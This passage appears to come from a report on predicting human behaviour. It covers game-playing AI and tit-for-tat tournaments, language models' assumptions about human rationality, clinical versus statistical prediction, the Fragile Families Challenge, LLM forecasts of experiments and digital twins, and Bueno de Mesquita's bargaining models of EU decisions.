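Later work suggests that training with many different simulated partners can partly replace human data. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program trained this way played with 25 people in one kitchen layout and beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. But partners who use different methods may still share the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program whose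 practice partners had all made onion soup. When a human partner wanted tomato soup, the program kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless.

### Tit-for-tat and its opponents

A simple rule can also beat elaborate strategies. The best-known example comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1980 invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, each of two players either cooperates or defects. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so in a single round the equilibrium is for both to defect. Axelrod's matches lasted 200 rounds, which gave players time to reward and punish each other.

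Tit-for-tat, the shortest of the 14 programs entered, won Axelrod's first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Many came from people trying to improve on tit-for-tat, but it won again.

Tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent in a match. It won Axelrod's tournaments on total points because it sustained cooperation with the many entries that also cooperated and lost little to the rest. Its success depended on which strategies were entered. Axelrod worked out that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. When someone submitted it to the second, it came 24th because some entries exploited its tolerance of single defections.

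Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident. While this lasts, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other does. One of their strategies cooperates with these probabilities:

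| What happened last round | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| I cooperated, the other defected | 1/2 |
| I defected, the other cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

This guarantees that the extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. The opponent scores the most by cooperating every time, which gives the opponent 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. A simple learner that adjusts its play to score more would therefore end up cooperating every time.

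Against tit-for-tat, the extortion strategy averages only about 1 point per round. The two scores in a long match with tit-for-tat are nearly equal, and since the extortioner's score is three times as far above 1 as its opponent's, they can be equal only if both are 1. Two extortioners also end up at 1 point each. A person who realises what is happening can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores. When Stewart and Plotkin reran Axelrod's tournament with these strategies in 2012, a generous variant of the extortion strategy, which accepts the smaller share, scored the highest total, ahead of tit-for-tat.

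Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used computers to train strategies against more than 170 others. All the resulting strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. They outperformed tit-for-tat, but they were tested against the same opponents they had trained against, so some of their success may be overfitting. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different kinds and found none that did well in all of them.

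Tit-for-tat is probably still a sensible choice for a player who knows nothing about the field of opponents, but one who knows it well can usually do better, as long as the field doesn't change.

### What language models expect of people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so they might have the knowledge that DORA lacked. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They asked models from 2024 which option people would take in 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

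When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule that people take the option with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. GPT-4o still predicted those choices better than the rule did, with a correlation of 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about monkeys, it predicted less rational choices, closer to what humans do.

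More reasoning raised GPT-4o's correlation with real choices from 0.48 to 0.61. It also raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation slightly, but increased its squared error from 0.137 to 0.160, probably because the reasoned predictions were all-or-nothing while real people were divided. People make a similar mistake when they interpret each other. When told someone's choice and asked what that person wanted, human participants gave almost the same answers as GPT-4o, and both assumed the choice was rational.

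The guessing game tests this in play. Alekseenko and colleagues described the opponents from earlier human experiments to five models and collected 50 guesses from each model for each experiment. They report that the models generally guessed lower than people. But a player who wants to win should guess lower than the average person, so the winning number is a fairer comparison. These are the results for three 18-player versions:

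| | Students, various subjects | Economics students | Conference professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| **Winning number** | **24.5** | **19.5** | **12.7** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Against both groups of students, almost every model's average guess was closer to the winning number than the average human guess was, but only two of the five models were closer against the professionals. Llama 4 Maverick made the classic error of overestimating its opponents, while the two GPT-4o models hardly distinguished professionals from students. Each model was also told in its instructions that it had the same skills as its opponents, so some guesses may be attempts to imitate a participant rather than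 to win.

In the two-player version, guessing 0 guarantees at least a tie, but none of the models reliably found this answer. Against economics students, their average guesses were between 19 and 26. So the same models reasoned too far in some games, where this hurt them, and not far enough in this one.

People in turn overestimate language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played the guessing game against two models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents*, they chose significantly lower numbers than against people, mainly because more of them chose 0. Both models had chosen 50. Participants who chose 0 still won despite misjudging the models, because with only three players the target was 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

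Newer models aren't clearly better at this game. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered 20 models into recorded games between people and gave them the averages from earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without built-in step-by-step reasoning, tied for the highest win rate at 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. How good 17% is depends on group size (a typical player in a group of ten wins a tenth of the time), so the gap between the models is more informative. GPT-4.1 got 78% of questions from an economics olympiad right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 95%, so knowing more economics didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol guess what people would do.

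Whether models still assume too much rationality depends on the model and the game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) includes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 resembled people in cooperation and bargaining games while GPT-4 was "hyper-rational". But in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several small open models made the opposite error. They cooperated more than 80% of the time when partners changed between rounds, while people cooperated 28.5% of the time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative.

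Models can also miss how people change during a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a game where four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a common pot. Each token put in returns 0.4 to every player, so the group gains but the giver loses 0.6. People typically start by giving about half and then give less each round. The models kept giving the same amount or gave more, at every size. These are small and fairly old models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

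Many recent tests in Diplomacy and negotiation pit programs against other programs. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy and outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. In a 2025 competition organised by Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm negotiators did better overall, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Both results are about strategy among machines, which can differ from strategy among people, as DORA showed.

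Much of the evidence of over-rational or over-generous behaviour comes from asking a model to play, which is different from asking it what people would do. Huang and colleagues tried both on a set of economic games. They measured how far, on a scale of 0 to 100, the model's answers would have to move on average to match the distribution of human answers. The gap was 26.7 when Claude Opus 5 played the first round many times, and 8.9 when it described how a population would answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap fell from 21.3 to 5.4. Chance differences between groups of people would produce a gap of about 2. Someone using these models to predict a crowd is therefore better off asking for the whole range of human answers than having the model play repeatedly in the crowd's place.

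## Evidence from life outcomes and behavioural experiments

Unlike the rules of a game, the rules that decide whether a patient relapses or a child does well at school are unknown. People who forecast such outcomes have to use judgement, a theory, or records of what happened to similar people. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed a number of studies in which psychologists had compared judgement with records.

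### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks about the case and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table turns the facts into a prediction, and everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Either method can use facts supplied by an expert, such as a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's anxiety.

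Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, on outcomes such as reoffending and success in training. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. By 1996 the collection had grown to 136 studies, which Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, sorted like this:

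| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinician clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

The eight wins for clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a summary that puts the clinicians' share at no more than 5%, which is slightly too low. In their full meta-analysis of the 136 studies, published in 2000, Grove and colleagues estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found a 13% advantage for formulas in its most rigorous subset.

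Nearly half the comparisons were ties, so "formulas beat experts" is an overstatement. But a formula costs almost nothing to apply, so a tie is usually a good reason to use it. The comparisons also favour formulas in one respect, because researchers can only run them where someone has recorded the outcomes of many similar cases, which is where formulas should do best.

Formulas do better partly because they are consistent, as Dawes found with models of experts' own judgements, and partly because they weight the evidence better. A clinician has to guess how much a previous hospital stay matters compared with a bad interview, while a statistician can estimate it, or at least avoid giving the interview too much weight. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview data, although an interview should give them more information.

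Clinicians and parole boards also get poor feedback. Many clinicians never hear what happened to a patient, and a parole board can't find out how the prisoners it refused to release would have behaved. A statistician with a file of 500 old cases sees all the recorded outcomes at once and doesn't have to remember them.

Meehl also described a case in which a clinician should beat a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. This causal reasoning works because the broken leg is decisive and too rare for the formula to include. But experts who look for such exceptions tend to find too many. Clinicians in these studies often had information that the formula lacked, so if they could reliably tell decisive facts from ordinary details, they should have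 won more than 8 of the 136 comparisons.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Most of the formulas in those studies were simple and used few variables. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested modern machine learning on much richer data. The data came from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000, using home visits, cognitive tests, and interviews with parents, teachers and the children themselves. The background data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables on each.

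Researchers had just collected the age-15 data but not yet released them. The organisers gave entrants six outcomes from that wave for half of the families and kept the rest for scoring. Entrants could use any method, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The score was again R², here measured against a baseline of predicting the average for every family. The slides for Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best result for each outcome. The last column converts R² into the reduction in typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from that baseline.

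| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Family's material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's school grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Caregiver took job training | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Caregiver lost a job | 0.03 | 1.5% |

The organisers also tried a benchmark regression with only four variables, chosen by an expert on families. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The benchmark was only slightly worse than the best of the 160 entries and beat many of them. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (Rigobon et al., 2019) describes an entry that combined three machine-learning methods and came first on three outcomes. Even that entry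 was at most 20% better than the average in squared error.

R² can be misleading for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that only 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% had a caregiver who had lost a job, which makes the R² values for the two outcomes hard to compare. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family would give a Brier score of about 0.056, and a model with an R² of 0.05 would score about 0.054. Both scores look excellent, even though neither set of predictions says much about which families will be evicted.

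For every outcome, the teams' two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual results, so averaging the predictions hardly helped. The largest errors were for families far from the average, such as those whose children had very high or very low grades. Cautious forecasts from weak information produce this pattern, because a forecaster who can't tell which families will be unusual should predict something near the average for all of them.

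These results do not prove that the outcomes were unpredictable, because the organisers had removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy, and entrants had only 2,121 families to learn from. But the task was easier than real forecasting in one way, since entrants could learn from other families' results at age 15. Sara McLanahan, who helped run both the Challenge and the original study, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's policy school, that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

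### Bella, Charles, Lola and Hennessey

To find out which, the researchers went and talked to the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of them, and chose many of the families because the winning model had badly misjudged the child's grades. They divide the error in two:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

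Children who would have identical answers to all 12,942 questions still differ in their grades. The irreducible error is the variance in grades within each such group, averaged over groups. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the group's true average, and it corresponds to bias² plus variance in the earlier formula.

These are four of the children, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4:

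| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the age-9 survey, and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term taking online classes in the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt kept her life stable |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought badly, but the lowest answer on the form was "not very close" |

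Lundberg and colleagues count all four as examples of irreducible error because no algorithm could have found these facts in the data. The rest of this report uses "irreducible" more strictly. A survey could have reduced two of the errors by asking about Lola's neighbour and giving Hennessey a more negative answer to choose. No survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded the later death of Bella's father. Charles's result was hard to predict partly because it measured his grades in one bad term. They recovered after his mother banned him from the basement, so his average over several years would probably have been easier to predict.

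The interviews are better for suggesting causes than for measuring them. An interviewer who asks enough questions about a child with poor grades will find something that could explain them, such as the loss of a father, but other children may have lost a father and kept their grades. The team took precautions, such as not telling the lead interviewer the predicted or actual grades, but they couldn't determine from 40 life stories how much of the total error was irreducible. They also didn't find a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. Different things mattered in each family, such as a gym that one boy's landlord had built for him in the basement.

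Learning error comes from estimating many quantities with limited data. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and the model included only the effects of single variables and pairs of variables, it would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from about 2,000 families. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding survey questions reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there is more to estimate. Surveys are expensive, so researchers can seldom add enough of both.

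### Data on whole countries

Government registers cover far more people than surveys do, which should reduce learning error. PreFer, a Dutch data challenge on predicting who will have a child, uses both kinds of data. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes a survey panel with many questions about each person, including known influences on fertility, and registers that cover the entire Dutch population but record less about each person. Comparing predictions from the two can show whether the number of people or the number of questions matters more, at least for predicting births.

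The best-known model trained on registers is life2vec, which Savcisens and colleagues built from the records of millions of Danes. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis or a new job, as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. In a test on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, its predictions of who had died were right about 78% of the time. That is well above chance, but far fewer than half of the whole population in that age range die within four years. If 2% do, and the model is equally accurate for those who live and those who die, only about 7% of the people it predicts will die would do so in that time.

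Adding more data may not improve predictions much if it is the wrong kind. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues found in 2021 that students' existing academic records predicted their later performance better than detailed tracking of their phones. The age-9 measure in the four-variable benchmark and last week's figure in the flu forecasts probably helped too because earlier outcomes tend to predict later ones.

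A model with a low R² can still be useful if it predicts better than the people now making the decisions. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing American judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% without increasing crime. This effect is hard to estimate because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released.

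### Social scientists predict society

Individual lives may be hard to predict because each one has its own accidents. National averages smooth those out, so experts on society might be expected to predict them better. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested this with a tournament during the first year of the Covid pandemic. Teams of social scientists received past data and made monthly forecasts, for a year ahead, of Americans' life satisfaction, political polarisation, ideological preferences, mood on social media, and racial and gender bias. The first round had 86 teams, and a second round six months later had 120, when teams could update their forecasts with new data.

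On average, the scientists predicted no better than simple statistical rules: the historical average, a random walk (which assumes next month will be like this month) or a straight line through the past data. They also did no better than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public.

Forecasts were more accurate when the scientists had published on the subject, worked in interdisciplinary teams, used simpler models or relied on past data. These are correlations, so simple models may not have caused the better results; perhaps experienced forecasters preferred them. The pandemic also makes it hard to know how far the result generalises. It gave experts a chance to foresee changes that a historical average would miss, but it was a shock that few of their theories covered.

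### Predicting the result of an experiment

In the tournament, the scientists had to predict both what would happen to American society and how people would react. An experiment removes most of the first problem because the researcher decides what will happen to the participants. The forecaster only has to predict how the average answer will change.

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They described a hypothetical participant to the model, showed it the text that one experimental group had read, and asked how that participant would answer. They repeated this for many kinds of participants and for each group, and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect.

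In their 2024 working paper, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so it can't simply have memorised the results. In the later version in *Nature*, the model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 "megastudies", which each compare many interventions at once, but the model again did about as well as pooled experts.

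Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, stresses that the predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as if the model had predicted no effect for any message. The model would identify the best message, but it would be no better than predicting no effect for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, until someone checked it against real results and learned to halve its estimates.

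GPT-4's advantage looks larger over individual experts than over a group. *Can large language models help predict results* tested it on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 researchers and an average of 0.61 for the researchers' individual forecasts. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07. In a second study, people from a university subject pool became more accurate when they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot. Bickley notes that in the 70 experiments, combining the model's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone, which suggests they make somewhat different mistakes.

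All of this concerns answers to survey questions shortly after reading a text, whereas field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on experiments from the economics literature, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Because the experiments were already published, a model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Published experiments may also have more predictable results than the ones researchers abandon.

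### Why averages are easier

A correlation of 0.85 for experiments and an R² of 0.05 for evictions can both be right, because predicting average differences between groups is easier than predicting individual outcomes. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy by 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a survey experiment. With 1,000 people in each group, the researcher can measure that shift fairly precisely, since individual differences mostly average out. But someone who knew only the exact effect could explain just 1% of the variation between individuals, because people differ in many other ways.

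The two tasks also differ in how far ahead they look. The survey answers came within minutes of the treatment, while the children in the Challenge had six years in which a parent could die or a family could move. Forecasts might be quite good for one child's answer to a question this afternoon but poor for a message's effect on national opinion in six years. The social scientists' tournament shows that averages can also be hard to predict, at least when the aim is to beat a forecast of "no change" and nobody knows what will cause the change.

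### Centaur

Psychologists have long built mathematical models of how people learn and choose, usually one for each kind of task. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to replace them with a single model, Centaur. They took Llama, Meta's open language model, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. Centaur had to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

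Centaur beat the specialised models in almost every experiment when tested on participants it had not seen. Its average log-loss, a measure of error like the Brier score, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for plain Llama. It also kept its advantage when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets.

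Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to pick option A, and Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that didn't depend on understanding the question. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur generates a whole run of choices by itself, instead of predicting the next one from a real person's record, its behaviour drifts away from human behaviour.

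These objections matter most to a forecaster when the rules change. If the next case resembles the training data and the person's recent choices are available, a shortcut that predicts well is good enough. After a rule change, such as a new government policy, a model that doesn't use the instructions will keep predicting the old behaviour. The specialised models are less accurate on familiar tasks, but they might do better under new rules because they specify what should change and why. The magic-carpet test doesn't settle this, because it changed the task's story but not its structure.

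The training data clearly accounted for most of this success. Plain Llama, whose original training text included a vast amount about human psychology, predicted slightly less accurately than the psychologists' equations. Another team trained a language model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Its predictions of how answers would be distributed in new studies were 26% closer to the actual results than those of the same model without that training. None of these successes came from deducing behaviour from a theory of what people want. Theory mainly helped researchers choose which experiments to run and which questions to ask.

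### Copies of individual people

Some companies and researchers want to simulate particular people. A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a person's earlier answers and predicts how that person would answer new questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their originals on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. Each twin had the person's answers to more than 500 questions, but the average correlation between twins and people was only about 0.2. The twins were also too similar to each other and too rational, the same faults that language models showed in simulated societies and games. Gupta (2026) reported in September, in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, that twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent.

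Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported a more favourable result after giving a model two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The model matched 69% of the participants' answers to a standard social survey. The participants matched 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. Long interviews may work better than questionnaires, but the measures also differ. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" matches 80% of them, but it would earn no credit on a correlation measure because it doesn't distinguish between people.

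van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, call simulated respondents unreliable as substitutes for people and study how to combine the two. In the simplest version, the estimate is

average model answer + average of (human answer − model answer),

where the first part uses a large number of simulated people and the second uses a smaller number of real ones. If the model says that 60% of the public supports a tax, but overestimates support by 7 points among 500 people who were actually asked, the estimate becomes 53%. The correction removes the model's bias whether or not anyone understands where it came from.

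The saving depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. With unlimited simulated answers and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the variance about as much as doubling the number of human participants. A correlation of 0.2, the average for the digital twins, reduces it about as much as adding 4% more participants, or 20 people in a survey of 500.

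## Evidence from real conflicts and negotiations

Governments, firms and armed groups choose their moves with each other in mind, so game theory seems like the natural tool for predicting those moves. To use it, someone must first estimate what each side wants and how badly.

### The expected-utility model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made forecasts this way since the early 1980s. The best-known version of the method, the expected-utility model, handles one issue at a time, and the issue has to fit on a line, such as the number of years before a regulation takes effect. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, pieced the procedure together from three decades of publications. It goes roughly like this:

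1. List the actors who can influence the decision. Give each one a position on the line, a power (how much it could sway the others if it tried) and a salience (how much it cares about this issue).
2. Find the position that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Actors with more power and salience get more votes, and they cast more of them when one option is much closer to their own position than the other.
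3. For each pair of actors, A and B, work out what A can expect from challenging B. The less B cares, the likelier B is to give in without a fight. If B resists, A's chance of winning depends on how many votes the other actors would add to each side.
4. Compare this with leaving B alone, in which case B may stay put or drift toward the winning position from step 2.
5. Repeat the calculation from B's side. If both expect to gain from a challenge, they clash. If only one does, the other gives way partly or completely. If neither does, nothing happens.
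6. Let each actor accept one of the offers it has received, normally the one that requires the smallest move. Then start the next round from the new positions.

The forecast is the winning position when the bargaining stops. The central formula, from step 3, is

value of challenging = s × [P × win + (1 − P) × lose] + (1 − s) × win,

where s is B's salience on a scale from 0 to 1 and P is A's chance of winning a fight. Suppose winning is worth 10 to A, losing costs 10, s is 0.8 and P is 0.4. The challenge is worth 0.8 × (4 − 6) + 0.2 × 10 = 0.4. A would probably lose a fight, but the challenge is still slightly worthwhile because B may not bother to fight.

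A much simpler method stops after step 1 and predicts the average position, weighted by power times salience. Here are three of the ten governments in one of Bueno de Mesquita's examples, a European negotiation over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars:

| Government | Position (years) | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 16 | 80 | 1,280 |
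| France | 10 | 16 | 60 | 960 |
| Greece | 7 | 8 | 70 | 560 |

The weighted average is (4 × 1,280 + 10 × 960 + 7 × 560) / 2,800, or about 6.7 years. France and Germany have equal power, but Germany cares more, so the result is a little closer to Germany's position.

With all ten governments, the weighted average is 7.4 years. Bueno de Mesquita's model gave 8.35, and the governments actually agreed on 8.83, so in this case the simulated bargaining improved the forecast. But when Scholz and colleagues ran their reconstruction for eight rounds, the winning position was 8.4 after the first round, 9.9 for the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The position never stabilized, so the forecast depended on when the analyst stopped the simulation. The results also depended heavily on the assumed probability that an unchallenged rival keeps its position, which is 0.5 in some publications and 1 in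 others. Scholz and colleagues couldn't reproduce a second published example at all. Their reconstruction may be at fault, since Bueno de Mesquita has not published the code, which belongs to a former firm.

### What "90% accurate" means

In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Rafsanjani as the men most able to dominate Iranian politics after Ayatollah Khomeini, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. This forecast was impressive, but people remember a forecaster's successes better than the failures, so a full record is stronger evidence than a single success.

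Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, evaluated Bueno de Mesquita's model for the agency. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) cites Feder's evaluations as showing about 90% accuracy in more than 1,700 cases. In an article published by the Hoover Institution, Feder says that the agency tested the model on "scores of issues" and that the forecasts came before the events, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

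Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Feder's 1995 study did use two standards. A forecast was "on target" if it was close to the outcome, and a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right.

| | On target | Bull's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Experts who supplied its inputs | about 90% | about 30% |

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the experts were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the second column, and that in Feder's cases the model was right whenever it disagreed with the experts.

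Both have a point. The 90% figure alone is very weak evidence for the model, since the people it was supposed to improve on did equally well. The bull's-eye figures are better evidence, although this account of them comes from the model's inventor. The experts supplied every position, power and salience, so the model had no information about the country that they lacked. The bull's-eye figures are evidence that it combined their judgements better than they could in their heads, as Dawes's formulas did for doctors and admissions committees. They don't show whether this takes a game-theoretic model of bargaining or whether a weighted average of the same inputs would have done as well.

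The quality of the inputs is another problem. Scholz and colleagues note that Bueno de Mesquita has never described in the open literature how to collect and interpret the experts' answers. This step might require considerable skill, because experts can disagree widely. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reports a survey in which 18 informants rated the power of EU institutions from 0 to 100. For laws on which the European Parliament gives only an opinion, their ratings of its power ranged from 0 to 75. Some of them may have had different policy areas in mind, but if a model needs a single number, that number will depend on who is asked.

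### Predicting European Union decisions

*The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, reports a large comparison of models on the same inputs. It covered 162 controversial issues in 66 proposed laws. For each issue, researchers placed the 15 member governments, the European Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, estimated how much each cared about the issue, and placed the final decision on the same scale.

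Some of the models in the book were procedural, meaning they derive the equilibrium from the formal rules about who can propose, amend or block a law. This is fairly pure reasoning from first principles, but the rules don't settle every detail. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén point out that scholars disagree about whether the Council, where the governments vote, or the Parliament moves first in drafting a compromise. Other models focused on the informal bargaining before the vote. The simplest of these, the compromise model, is just the average of the actors' positions, weighted by power and salience.

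The compromise model predicted best, but Golub reports that it typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the voting rule and the Parliament's role. Someone who always guessed 50 would miss by 25 points on average if decisions were spread evenly along the scale, and by more if many fell near the ends. Golub also cites Achen's finding that a plain average of the positions, which ignores power and salience, was just as accurate.

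Bueno de Mesquita later tested the expected-utility model and a more complex successor on the same 162 issues. The errors are in points:

| Method | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility model | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| New model | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Average weighted by salience | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Average weighted by salience and voting power | 23.7 | 14.0 |

The first three rows treat all the actors as equally powerful. The expected-utility model therefore started from the same information as the average in the third row, but its rounds of challenges and offers added almost 8 points of error. The new model roughly tied with the average. Bueno de Mesquita cites one theory-based method that did better, a bargaining model by Schneider, Finke and Bailer with an average error of 19.5.

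Bueno de Mesquita defends these models by arguing that they are meant for situations where the actors can threaten each other, while EU governments meet constantly, trade favours and mostly cooperate. On the 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on, where confrontation was more likely, the new model had an average error of 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the salience-weighted average.

The new model did best on nine further issues, for which experts had also estimated each actor's resolve, meaning its willingness to hold out for its position instead of settling. Its average error there was 8.9, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the same resolve, the model's error rose to 22.2. So the model can beat an average if it has good information about resolve, but can do much worse without it. Nine issues is a small sample, and the weighted average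 did not use the resolve estimates.

The average probably succeeds partly because mistakes in the data have little effect on it. If researchers misplace one of 17 equally weighted actors by 20 points, the average moves by only 1.2. If a procedural model gives that actor the deciding vote, its prediction can move by the full 20. The weights may also have been wrong. According to Golub, studies have repeatedly found that governments with more votes get decisions no closer to what they want than governments with fewer votes, and sometimes further from it.

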